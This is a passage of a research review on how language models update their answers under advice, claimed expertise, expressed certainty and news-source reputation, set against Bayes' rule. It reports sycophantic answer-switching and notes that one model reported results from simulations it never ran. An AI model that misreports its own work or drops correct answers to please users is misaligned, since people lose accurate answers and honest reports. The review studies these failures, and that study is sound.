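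The researchers rescaled Gemma's token probabilities to fit its accuracy on 40,000 other questions, and used the results as its credences. They compared its final credence with that of an ideal observer who starts from Gemma's first credence and applies Bayes' rule using the adviser's stated accuracy.

When Gemma could not see its first answer, opposing advice changed the answer 85 percent of the time. Opposing advice moved Gemma's credence 2.58 times as far as it would have moved the ideal observer's, while supporting advice moved it 1.095 times as far. In a larger run with 10,000 questions per condition, Kumaran and colleagues found the credence at which opposing advice overturned half of the answers. This threshold is the adviser's implied reliability, and the table's log-odds are calculated from it.

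| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Credence at which half the answers changed | Implied log-odds shift | Shift under Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.77 | 1.21 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.92 | 2.44 | 0.41 |
| 70% | 0.96 | 3.18 | 0.85 |

Gemma treated an adviser that was right 50 percent of the time as if it were right 77 percent of the time. It also overreacted to differences in accuracy. Raising the adviser's accuracy from 50 to 70 percent increased the shift by 1.97, more than twice the correct amount. The much smaller Gemma in the hint-following experiments, however, hardly responded to stated accuracy.

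The prompt said that the adviser had been trained on exactly the same dataset as the model, which might excuse some of this behaviour. Two such models would probably share mistakes, which makes their agreement less informative. But shared mistakes strengthen an objection only if the adviser is more likely to be right than the answer it disputes, so they can't justify dropping an answer held with 0.90 confidence when the adviser is right only 60 percent of the time.

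The ratios of 2.58 and 1.095 exaggerate the difference between the effects of opposing and supporting advice because they compare changes in probability, and a credence of 0.80 can fall by 0.80 but rise by only 0.20. If a model treated an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time as right 90 percent of the time, whichever side the adviser took, its log-odds would shift by the same amount in either direction. Yet starting from 0.80, its credence would move 2.9 times as far as the ideal observer's after disagreement and 1.7 times as far after agreement.

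Even after this correction, Gemma still gave an adviser more weight for disagreeing than for agreeing. If it had used the table's reliabilities for its 60 and 70 percent advisers when they agreed with it, a credence of 0.80 would have risen 3.1 and 1.8 times as far as the ideal observer's. Even if it had weighed the 80, 90 and 100 percent advisers perfectly, the average ratio for supporting advice would have been about 1.6, well above 1.095.

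It is less clear whether a single r could fit the opposing advice at every level of credence. Kumaran and colleagues found that the size of Gemma's updates depended on its initial credence differently from the ideal observer's. Under Bayes' rule, the fall in percentage points is largest at a middling credence that depends on r. With an adviser of r = 0.8, the fall is largest when the initial credence is 0.67, and with r = 0.96, when it is 0.83. A mismatch with the curve for the stated accuracy could therefore simply mean that the implied r was larger. Results from other experiments conflict, since the hint-following study found nearly constant shifts and the arithmetic experiments by Kawada and Kellis did not.

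### The model's own answer

Showing Gemma its first answer raised its credence in that answer by about 21 points, and Gemma never changed an answer it could see when there was no opposing advice. An independent adviser with r = 0.89 would produce the same rise for an answer that started at 0.75.

Kumaran and colleagues ran further experiments to find the cause and found that Gemma was not simply copying the displayed answer. On a task where it had to pick the even number out of two, Gemma changed the displayed answer 74.5 percent of the time when the researchers had replaced it with the wrong number, and 8.8 percent of the time when the answer was its own. But the effect disappeared when the latitude prompt attributed the displayed answer to another model of similar size, with Gemma changing a visible answer 33.2 percent of the time and a hidden one 31.3 percent of the time.

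The next table shows how far each model's final credence in its first answer was above or below the ideal observer's, in percentage points.

| Condition | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice, answer hidden | +0.1 | −7.9 | −15.4 |
| No advice, answer visible | +21.0 | +14.4 | +13.6 |
| Supporting advice, answer hidden | +5.1 | +2.7 | −1.5 |
| Opposing advice, answer hidden | −30.0 | −33.8 | −31.2 |
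| Opposing advice, answer visible | +8.6 | +0.7 | −25.0 |

In an ordinary conversation, the model can see its answer when the user objects. An experiment limited to that condition would have shown Gemma 3 27B to be almost exactly right on average, because its bias toward its own answer offset its overreaction to the adviser. The two errors did not offset each other in GPT-4o, which changed answers it could see 83.8 percent of the time under opposing advice, compared with 39.2 percent for each Gemma model.

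The overreaction ratios were 3.40 for Gemma 3 27B and 2.44 for GPT-4o, but Gemma 3 12B provides the least confounded evidence. GPT-4o's credence was 15 points too low even without advice, so perhaps half of its shortfall under opposing advice came from being asked again.

Kumaran and colleagues could not obtain token probabilities for o1-preview, but it also changed its answers less often when they were visible (18.1 percent) than when they were hidden (42.6 percent). A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek chat model changed its answer more often after agreement (47.2 percent) than after disagreement (33.7 percent), and the adviser's accuracy made no significant difference.

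All five models are now old. A newer study, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), tested the own-answer effect on six open-weight models and found that they assigned up to 26 percent more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for its confidence improved calibration without retraining.

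The size of the effect may depend on how the experimenter measures credence. Kumaran (2026) concludes in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that token probabilities follow the evidence for an answer, while stated confidence follows the model's readiness to commit to it. A model could therefore state higher confidence in its own answer without assigning it a higher probability.

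### Right and wrong suggestions

A coherent model should adopt right suggestions more often than wrong ones, even without being told which are right, if its own credences carry any information. In that case, right suggestions will start with higher credences on average.

*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates in 17 models on three sets of medical questions. Each model first chose between a wrong option and "None of the above". If it correctly chose "None of the above", it was asked in the next turn to consider a new option, either the right answer or another wrong one, and to stick or switch. The models answered without written reasoning.

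| Model | MedQA: wrong / right adopted | JAMA cases: wrong / right adopted | MedMCQA: wrong / right adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% / 93% | 20% / 93% | 21% / 89% |
| GPT-4o | 15% / 92% | 53% / 94% | 37% / 91% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39% / 92% | 60% / 93% | 39% / 86% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 49% / 48% | 47% / 47% | 48% / 53% |
| Average of 17 models | 36% / 66% | 48% / 71% | 43% / 67% |

On average, the 17 models that Guo and colleagues tested adopted right suggestions more often than wrong ones, by 23 to 29 percentage points, so most models were using what they knew about medicine as well as the fact that someone had made a suggestion. Guo and colleagues say that most of the models tend towards "blind switching", which means adopting right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate. That description fits Qwen 3 at 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and, on most of the question sets, the two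 models with 1 billion.

No value of the reliability estimate r explains the behaviour of the larger Qwen 3 models. Qwen 3 32B answered 61 to 70 percent of the questions correctly when it saw all the options at once, so its credences were informative. The researchers attribute the pattern to a tendency to agree with the user, but a model that only agreed would switch nearly every time, and these models switched about half the time.

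In another test, the models had to keep a correct answer while wrong options were introduced one at a time. The three Qwen 3 models kept it to the end on about 6 percent of MedQA questions and 13 percent of the others. They kept a correct "None of the above" at almost the same rates. Deciding by coin toss at each turn would give 6.25 percent over four turns and 12.5 percent over three, so these models may have been choosing more or less at random whether to keep their answer or switch.

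The second test also checks coherence by presenting the alternatives either together or separately. A model that prefers the right answer to every alternative should choose it in both cases. GPT-5.2 nearly did, losing 0.8 to 2.5 points of accuracy when the alternatives arrived separately. Llama 3.1 70B lost 17 to 29 points. Sampling explains part of such a loss, since each turn gives the model another chance to pick an answer it doesn't favour.

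GPT-5.2 changed its answer more often when no option was right. It kept "None of the above" through every wrong suggestion on 49 to 70 percent of questions, whereas it kept right answers on 76 to 90 percent. This may still be coherent, because exam questions nearly always include the right answer among their options, so a model could reasonably begin with a low credence in "None of the above".

### Can the models do the calculation?

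Incoherent responses to advice would be unsurprising if language models couldn't handle probabilities at all. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) looked for Dutch books, sets of bets that are each fair by the model's own probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. A model that gives 0.6 to an event and 0.5 to its opposite would pay 1.10 for two bets that together return 1.

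Researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B on 30 groups of related forecasting questions. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, more than half of the groups allowed a Dutch book in nearly every comparison. When they asked the questions within one conversation, the share fell to 10 percent for Gemini and to a single group for Gemma. Experimenters who measure a model's prior and posterior in separate conversations may therefore detect incoherence unrelated to the adviser.

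Filbry and colleagues also tested how closely models follow Bayes' rule when updating. In one task, the models had to identify an invented protein class from a series of experiments, with every prior and likelihood given in the prompt. Without written reasoning, every model tested diverged quickly from Bayes' rule. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the exact posterior almost perfectly. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from simulations it had never run, but it came close to the correct posterior once it could execute code.

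Language models can therefore follow Bayes' rule when they reason and are given the likelihoods. A user's objection doesn't include likelihoods, so the model must estimate them. Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 the adviser's accuracy but asked for an immediate answer, and a model that reasoned might have done better. But reasoning isn't sufficient. The small models in the hint-following study reasoned at length and still gave almost the same weight to accurate and useless predictors.

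Tests of other kinds of evidence give mixed results. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) found that models' behaviour was generally consistent with Bayesian accounts of perception. But some accurate models failed to show the skill needed to discount an unreliable speaker. When either text or images were a much poorer guide than the other, these models did not give the poorer guide less weight.

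Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o questions along with passages of varying quality. Sound supporting passages raised the models' confidence, as they should. Irrelevant passages should have changed nothing, but on science questions they lowered GPT-3.5's stated confidence from 0.85 to 0.71 and its accuracy from 67 to 53 percent.

The passages most relevant to source reliability gave the right answer but attributed it to a guess or a vague memory. They raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the science questions from 67 to 85 percent, while its stated confidence slipped from 0.85 to 0.84. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 73 to 88 percent, while its confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.90. For the same source, estimating r from the models' answers would therefore give a higher value than estimating it from their stated confidence.

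Kim and colleagues also report that the models often did not become less confident when a passage contradicted the truth. This is weaker evidence of incoherence, because the researchers recorded confidence in whatever answer the model gave after reading the passage, and a model that has accepted a false explanation can coherently be confident in its new answer. With false explanations of arithmetic problems, GPT-3.5's confidence rose from 0.74 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell from 8 to 2 percent.

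### Adding parameters

A defender of coherence can reply that a single r is too simple, and that a user's reliability should be described by two rates, one for objecting to wrong answers (T) and one for objecting to right ones (F). An objection then multiplies the odds that the answer is wrong by T/F, and agreement multiplies the odds that it is right by (1 − F)/(1 − T). For the cautious user, who seldom objects and is nearly always right when they do, these ratios are 10 and 1.2. A model should therefore react strongly to this user's objections and barely at all to their agreement, which resembles what Gemma did.

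Kumaran and colleagues' prompt rules out this defence, however, because it stated the adviser's overall accuracy. Gemma was right on about 75 percent of the questions. If T and F are the same for all questions, a 60 percent adviser must satisfy

0.75 × (1 − F) + 0.25 × T = 0.60

This gives F = 0.2 + T/3, so T/F is at most 1.9, when T = 1, but Gemma's threshold of 0.92 requires a ratio of 11.5. For the 50 percent adviser, the ratio is at most 1.5, but the threshold requires 3.3. The defence could still hold for an ordinary user whose accuracy nobody has stated.

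The defender could also let trust vary by question, since an adviser may know more about Thailand than about Peru. Kawada and Kellis give another reason to look beyond a source's overall accuracy. In their arithmetic experiments, eight of nine models gained accuracy from a source that was always wrong by a small margin, on problems that they solved 10 percent of the time on their own. A near miss can help a model find the right answer, and r doesn't measure this. They also found that, for all nine models, the best rule for using a source depended on the model's competence at the problem as well as on the source.

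Each extra parameter makes the theory harder to refute. Suppose an experimenter measures how a model responds to one adviser's agreement and disagreement on N two-answer questions. This gives 2N shifts to explain.

| What the model is supposed to assume | Numbers to fit | Constraints left to test | What would refute it, apart from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One r | 1 | 2N − 1 | Shifts that differ between questions, or between agreement and disagreement |
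| One T and one F | 2 | 2N − 2 | Shifts that differ between questions |
| One r for each question | N | N | Unequal shifts for agreement and disagreement on the same question |
| T and F for each question | 2N | 0 | Agreement and disagreement that both raise, or both lower, the same credence |

The last account fits any pair of shifts in opposite directions. DeepSeek's results may not fit even this account, because the model's average credence in its first answer fell both after agreement (by 20 points) and after disagreement (by 17). But the second prompt may have lowered its credence whatever the adviser said, as happened with GPT-4o.

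An account in which trust varies by question becomes testable again if something other than the response predicts that trust. The hint-following study gave each question one susceptibility shared by three sources. This model fits 3N shifts across N questions with N + 2 parameters, and it predicted held-out responses. Stating a source's accuracy also helps, because its reliabilities on individual questions must average to that figure.

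Kumaran and colleagues found that separate weights for opposing and supporting advice improved their statistical model of Gemma's behaviour. They fitted it to factual questions, and it also predicted Gemma's responses on arithmetic problems. The extra weights therefore captured something stable about Gemma, but this could be either a bias or a belief about the adviser, since both would be equally predictable if stable.

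None of the accounts in the table explains why Gemma kept its earlier answers when they were visible, since it did so even when the adviser gave no answer. One would also have to assume that Gemma treated its own earlier answer as new testimony from a source that was right about 89 percent of the time, but treated the same answer from a model of similar size as worthless.

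## How do credentials, confidence and stated accuracy change the weight of a claim?

Users may say that they are doctors, that they are certain, or that they read something on a news site, but they seldom say how often they are right. The listener has to work out what each remark implies about the speaker's reliability, r.

### What a claimed credential is worth

A user who writes "I'm a pharmacist, and the answer is B" has made two assertions, and the model usually can't check either. Suppose that 60 percent of the people who claim expertise have it, that experts are right 95 percent of the time, and that everyone else is right 65 percent of the time. The reliability of someone who claims expertise is the weighted average:

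r = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.83

The 60 percent depends on how many users are experts and how often other people pretend to be. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users are experts. If 30 percent of the experts mention their expertise and 5 percent of the others falsely claim it, 60 experts and 40 non-experts make the claim. The 900 users who claim nothing include 140 experts, so their average reliability is 0.70. The claim is therefore informative even though two in five of the people who make it are lying. On a two-answer question, a model with a credence of 0.80 in its own answer should keep that answer when an ordinary user disagrees but switch when a self-described expert does.

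If the credential were verified, r would be 0.95 and the user's answer would gain 2.94 in log-odds, compared with 1.59 for a claimed credential and 0.83 for none.

The user's answer is also evidence about whether their credential is real. Suppose the model gives A a credence of 0.95 and a self-described expert says B. A real expert would say B 9.5 percent of the time, and a pretender would say it 36.5 percent of the time. The probability that the user is an expert falls from 0.60 to 0.28, while the credence in B rises from 0.05 to 0.20. As with any speaker of unknown reliability, the 0.28 applies only to what the user says next.

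### Claimed and described experts

Two studies seem to disagree about whether expertise affects language models at all. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine. It added a one-line hint to the questions, such as "A person who is Professor thinks the answer is B." The hints used four levels of expertise in each field, and each person endorsed the right answer in one prompt and a wrong answer in another.

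The table gives the accuracy of five of these models on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The figures are each model's accuracy without a hint plus the changes that Mammen and colleagues report.

| Model | No hint | Student endorses right answer | Physician endorses right answer | Student endorses wrong answer | Physician endorses wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 54% | 42% | 92% | 52% | 19% |
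| Qwen2.5-14B | 52% | 59% | 92% | 70% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 28% | 94% | 36% | 27% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 28% | 74% | 96% | 20% | 9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 26% | 57% | 99% | 48% | 8% |

All five models followed the board-certified physician more than the first-year medical student. Mammen and colleagues call this authority bias and treat it as a vulnerability, but a Bayesian listener would also give more weight to a physician. By the figures in the table, DeepSeek's accuracy would improve with advice from any physician who was right more than 48 percent of the time. The researchers also warn that when a physician endorsed a wrong answer, models often became more confident in their errors. A listener with good reason to trust physicians would become more confident too.

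The models' response to students is harder to defend. DeepSeek, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama scored lower when a first-year medical student endorsed the right answer than when the student endorsed a wrong one. They moved away from the student's choice, which would make sense only if such students did worse than guessing.

The scores without a hint are a poor baseline, so it is safer to compare one level of expertise with another. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose by 18 points when a student endorsed a wrong answer, so the extra line must have helped it in some way unrelated to the advice. Mammen and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models are about as susceptible as other models, but they read the probabilities of the answer letters directly, without letting the models write anything first, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking's 26 percent is close to chance. The experiment therefore can't show whether written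 reasoning would have helped.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *When Truth Is Overridden* that stated expertise made almost no difference. They tested seven models with about 7 billion parameters each on MMLU benchmark questions preceded by a wrong opinion. In the main comparison, the user claimed to be a beginner, an intermediate or an expert in the question's subject, with introductions such as "As a Novice in High-school Statistics, I have just started exploring this topic". In another condition, the prompt attributed the opinion to a third person described in nearly the same words.

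The next table shows how often the four instruction-tuned models agreed with the wrong opinion.

| Model | User claims to be a beginner | User claims to be an expert | Third person is a beginner | Third person is an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43% | 40% | 23% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 46% | 24% | 35% |
| Mistral 7B | 63% | 62% | 40% | 45% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 78% | 78% | 51% | 61% |

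Users who claimed to be experts got no more agreement than users who claimed to be beginners. But when the prompt described someone else, expertise raised agreement by 6 to 11 points. The other three models, OPT, Pythia and Falcon, showed no consistent effect of third-person expertise.

This removes most of the apparent conflict, because Mammen and colleagues always described a third person. Their labels were also more specific than those of Wang and colleagues, whose generated introductions included "As a Capable in Econometrics". That may be why Mammen and colleagues found larger effects. They also measured accuracy instead of agreement with a wrong opinion, but either measure would show whether a model was following the source.

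A larger experiment also found that models respond differently to a user who claims expertise than to an expert described in the prompt. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models on about 42,600 short-answer factual questions. Average accuracy varied by at most 2 points depending on whether the user claimed to be an expert in the area, an expert in a different area or not an expert. When the prompt attributed a wrong answer to an expert in the area, accuracy fell by 16 points from a baseline of 57 percent.

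Doubt about whether users are telling the truth can't fully explain the difference. By the calculation above, a claimed credential deserves less weight than a genuine one, but it still deserves some. People also have little reason to pretend to be beginners, so a self-described expert should carry more weight than a self-described beginner. And the model has only the user's word that the professor in the hint exists. In the second table, all four models agreed more with a user who admitted to being a beginner than with a described expert, an ordering that no estimate of how often people lie about their credentials would produce.

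Wang and colleagues' explanation, based on the models' internal activations, is that models don't encode the user's expertise. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average activations for the three levels of claimed expertise pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities between 0.90 and 0.997, where 1 means identical directions. But the activations for third-person prompts also clustered together regardless of expertise, even though Llama's agreement on those prompts differed by 11 points between beginners and experts, so the measure evidently misses differences that affect the answer.

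Mammen and colleagues found an internal direction related to expertise by contrasting answers written in expert and novice styles. All the answers were correct, and none named a speaker. Subtracting this direction from a model's activations made the model less likely to follow a physician's endorsement of a wrong answer. This suggests that models associate the label "physician" with the way experts write. The intervention may not be desirable, though, because a model that ignores physicians also loses the benefit of their correct answers.

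### What "I'm certain" is worth

A user's certainty is evidence only if people are more likely to express it when they are right. Suppose that users are right 70 percent of the time, and that they say "I'm certain" with 40 percent of their right answers and 20 percent of their wrong ones. The reliability of someone who says it is

r = 0.7 × 0.4 / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.82

For someone who doesn't use the phrase, r is 0.64. The phrase doubles the odds that the user is right because people use it twice as often when they are right as when they are wrong. If they used it equally often in both cases, r would stay at 0.70 however emphatic they were. Stated percentages work the same way. If users who say they are 99 percent sure are right 75 percent of the time, r is 0.75.

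Models do respond to expressed confidence. In the experiment by De Marez and colleagues, users who sounded very sure changed far more of the models' answers than users who sounded very unsure. Seo and colleagues compared 21 ways of presenting an opinion, and "I am not very sure that the answer is X" was the least persuasive, whether the opinion was right or wrong. For right opinions, the user's confidence mattered most on the hardest questions, which is reasonable because the models mostly knew the answers to the easy ones already.

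Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested 18 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on about 66,000 false statements, such as "London is the capital of France", phrased in 19 ways. They counted a model as persuaded only if it both affirmed the false statement and denied the true one. Phrasings hedged with a word like "might" were among the least persuasive, and those that cited an authority were among the most persuasive. Both effects make sense if models are judging reliability. But commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France") and sentences addressed to a child ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London") were also among the most persuasive, and neither gives any sign that the speaker is well informed.

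Most of these experiments used open models with short factual questions. Krastev, Sweatman and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Fragility in Large Language Models*, tested how four frontier models responded to misinformation in longer requests. They wrote 320 prompts on ten subjects, varying the user's open-mindedness, role and purpose and the complexity of the request, and rated how strongly 2,560 replies corrected the false claim. The models corrected it less often and less effectively when the prompt gave the user an expert role, had a closed-minded framing, or asked for something creative. The odds of a strong correction were 74 percent lower for Gemini 2.5 Pro than for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If Claude had strongly corrected 80 percent of the claims, Gemini would have strongly corrected about 51 percent.

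The weaker corrections given to users in the expert role seem to contradict Wang and colleagues, but they may reflect politeness to experts rather than the model assigning the claim a higher probability. The effect of creative purpose supports this reading, since a request for a short story is no evidence for the claim the story contains. To separate belief from politeness, an experimenter would have to ask the model for the probability of the claim as well as rate its reply.

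None of these studies shows whether models give expressed confidence too much weight or too little. The correct weight depends on how often people who say "I'm certain" are right, but the experimenters chose the claims, so their imaginary users had no track record. *SWAY*, a 2026 method that measures how the commitment in a user's wording affects sycophancy without needing an answer key, can't supply that track record either. A researcher could collect real users' answers and statements of confidence, measure how often each phrase accompanied a right answer, and compare the result with the log-odds shift the phrase produces in a model.

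### Newspapers and other known sources

A model may have learned about a news site's record in training. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models use this knowledge. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told each model that a particular site had given some figure and asked, "What do you think now?" The figure was either correct or wrong by a factor of two or three. The 132 news sites varied in popularity and in their scores on a composite of published reliability ratings. The experiment had about 670,000 trials.

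The models barely distinguished between reliable and unreliable sites. The rank correlation between a site's reliability and the size of the model's revision was 0.03 overall, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The highest value for any model was 0.06, for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. In comparisons that held the question and the size of the error constant, models made the larger revision for the more reliable site only 51 or 52 percent of the time. Revision size had a very small correlation with a site's popularity too, though at 0.07 it was about twice as high. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models use popularity as a shortcut for trustworthiness.

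Some of this insensitivity may be reasonable. A site's general rating may be a poor guide to whether it has the right figure for Haiti's pupil-teacher ratio in 1984, and the researchers acknowledge that credibility can depend on the subject. The models also made no revision in 48 percent of trials, which limits how much any source could matter. Still, a well-informed listener should trust the better newspaper somewhat more when both report the same number.

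The larger and newer models were better at accepting claims that improved their answers and resisting those that made them worse, but they were no better at distinguishing between sources. GPT-5 kept 92 percent of its correct answers, the most of any model, yet its correlation with site reliability was only 0.032. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

A model could fail this test because it doesn't know which sites are reliable or because it doesn't use what it knows. To separate these explanations, Ashkinaze and colleagues asked models to rate each source before revising their answers. The ratings correlated at 0.41 with the published scores, so the models knew something about the sources. The models' revisions correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings but only 0.089 with the published scores. Asking for a rating roughly tripled the models' sensitivity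 to actual reliability, but left it low.

The 0.46 may exaggerate how well the models applied their ratings. The request for a rating was in the same prompt as the claim, so a model may have rated a source lower because its figure looked wrong. The rating and the revision would then agree because both depended on the claim's plausibility, and their agreement would be weak evidence of how much the model uses the site's reputation. Asking for the ratings in a separate conversation would avoid this problem.

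Another prompt told the models to weigh the evidence in proportion to the source's reliability, as a Bayesian would. This also made them more sensitive to reliability, but they revised too much and abandoned more correct answers. To test whether the models were ignoring the sites because they doubted the user's report of what a site had said, the researchers told GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini that a web search had confirmed the report. The results were similar.

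Models seem to respond better to a source's quality when the prompt describes it than when they have to recall it. Shapira and colleagues found that frontier models were more likely to adopt wrong answers from experts and textbooks than from users. But even an explicit description may have little effect, since the small models in the hint-following study barely responded to stated accuracy.

### How firmly to hold a belief

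A source's reliability should also affect how much evidence it takes to change the listener's mind later. Two people may think a coin has a 0.5 chance of landing heads, one after seeing one head in two tosses and the other after seeing 20 in 40. If they started with no opinion about the coin and now see another head, the first should move to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51. A belief based on a poor source should likewise change more easily than the same belief based on a good one.

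*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of stated accuracy with a source that reports a coin's probability of heads. The prompt describes the source's previous reports as accurate either 95 or 55 percent of the time. The model estimates the probability, then sees 16 new tosses and estimates it again.

For comparison, they describe an ideal observer who considers two possibilities. With probability r, the source is right and the coin lands heads at the stated rate s. Otherwise, the report is uninformative and every rate is equally likely. Before any tosses, the observer's probability of heads is

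r × s + (1 − r) × 0.5

After m tosses with k heads, let L be the probability of those tosses if the stated rate is right, s^k × (1 − s)^(m − k), and let B be their average probability over all possible rates. The probability that the source is right becomes

r × L / (r × L + (1 − r) × B)

The observer then averages the stated rate and the estimate from the tosses alone, (k + 1)/(m + 2), weighting the stated rate by the probability that the source is right and the other estimate by the probability that it is wrong. If the source reports a rate of 0.75, the observer's probability of heads is as follows.

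| Evidence | Source accurate 95% of the time | Source accurate 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| The report alone | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| The report and 8 heads in 16 tosses | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| The report and 4 heads in 16 tosses | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Eight heads in 16 tosses is mildly surprising if the true rate of heads is 0.75, so the observer still mostly trusts the reliable report but loses much of their trust in the unreliable one. Four heads in 16 is so unlikely at that rate that the observer rejects both reports. A good listener should therefore give an unreliable report less weight from the start and reject it sooner when the evidence contradicts it.

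Li and colleagues tested six open models this way, asking for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses. Only Qwen3-32B both discounted the unreliable report at first and dropped it more readily after the new tosses. Llama 3.1 8B did neither. Qwen3-8B initially gave the two reports equal weight, but after the new tosses it kept 77 percent of the reliable report's weight and 30 percent of the unreliable one's. Gemma 3 12B discounted the unreliable report but didn't drop it.

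The next table gives the figures for the three larger models. The initial effect is 1 if the model's estimate fully follows the stated rate and 0 if the stated rate has no effect on it. The share kept is the fraction of that effect that remains after 16 tosses with either 25 or 75 percent heads. The last row comes from applying the ideal observer's formula to stated rates of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75.

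| | Initial effect: 95% source | Initial effect: 55% source | Share kept: 95% source | Share kept: 55% source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.99 | 0.82 | 83% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 88% | 74% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.88 | 0.74 | about 30% | about 30% |
| Ideal observer | 0.95 | 0.55 | 7% | 8% |

Even Qwen3-32B gave both reports far too much weight. It should have discounted the unreliable source much more, and it kept most of the reliable report's influence after tosses that should have nearly eliminated it. The ideal observer keeps about the same small share of both reports because these tosses usually outweigh the report, whichever source made it. Tosses with 50 percent heads would better test whether a model keeps more of a reliable report's influence than an unreliable one's.

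The wording of the question also changed how much weight the models gave a reported rate. When Li and colleagues asked for the probability that the next toss would be heads, Llama 3.1 8B went from ignoring the new tosses to treating the report as worth 54 of them. Qwen3-8B began to discount the unreliable source, which it had not done before. An ideal observer would give the same answer to both questions, apart from the change of scale.

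Li and colleagues propose that models work out how much evidence supports a belief from the text each time they answer, rather than storing it. They base this on a related task in which models saw either 64 tosses or a summary of the counts. When the nine open models answered directly, they treated the 64 tosses as worth from 20 to 53 new ones, and the summary as worth from 9 to 151. When three of the Qwen models reasoned first, they wrote out the counts and added the new tosses, and both forms were then worth 58 to 67. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight close to 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary 55 to 73 percent of the weight it gave the tosses.

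## Do models give users extra weight because they are users?

When a user tells a language model that the answer is B, the model could move toward B for two reasons. The statement is some evidence that B is right, and training on human ratings may have rewarded agreeing with the user, who is usually also the person reading the reply. Source-reliability models cover only the first reason. If the second also applies, part of the model's apparent trust in the user does not depend on how often the user is right.

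The approval explanation has two versions. In one, the model works out during the conversation which answer this user would like. In the other, training has left a habit of agreeing with stated opinions, which operates whether or not agreement would please anyone. The predictions differ:

| Situation | The user is a source of information | The model aims to please this user | Training left a habit of agreeing with users |
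|---|---|---|---|
| An equally reliable person makes the same claim | Same shift | Smaller shift | Smaller shift |
| A more reliable source contradicts the user | The source wins | The user wins | Depends on how strong the habit is |
| The user cannot see the answer | Same shift | Smaller shift | Same shift |

### The same claim from someone else

Small open models usually give more weight to a user's opinion than to anyone else's. Wang and colleagues found that seven models agreed with a wrong opinion 13.6 percentage points more often, on average, when the user stated it in the first person than when the prompt attributed it to a third person. All seven showed the gap, including OPT, Pythia and Falcon, which had no instruction tuning, so training on human ratings can't be the only cause. A model might pick up part of this tendency by learning to predict text in which people agree with whoever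 they are answering.

Atwell and colleagues measured the gap in log-odds, using questions about how an unfinished conversation would end, whether an action was moral and whether a custom was acceptable. Each question came with a piece of evidence for one outcome, X. In a negotiation, for example, the evidence might be that both sides were willing to compromise. They asked for the probability of X in three ways:

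- With no opinion, the prompt said "Suppose we know that" the evidence holds.
- With a third party's opinion, a person with a common first name believed X because of the evidence.
- With the user's opinion, the prompt said "I believe" X because of the evidence.

The difference in log-odds between the second and third prompts is the extra weight the model gives the user.

| Model | Shift from no opinion to a named person's opinion | Further shift when the opinion is the user's |
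|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

All six models gave the user significantly more weight than the named person, but by very different amounts. If a model gave X a probability of 0.50 after the named person's opinion, the extra shift for the user would raise it to 0.76 for Llama 3.2 1B and 0.52 for GPT-4o-mini. The size of the shift also depends on how the estimates are obtained. When Atwell and colleagues sampled five estimates per question instead of taking the single most likely one, the extra shift fell to 0.35 for Llama 3.2 1B and stayed at 0.08 for GPT-4o-mini.

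The first column probably understates how much a third party's opinion counts. The prompt with no opinion presents the evidence as known, while the other two only mention it as somebody's reason for their opinion. A careful listener would become a little less sure of the evidence but would also hear an opinion in favour of X, and the two effects would partly cancel. The second column doesn't have this problem, because its two prompts differ only in who holds the belief.

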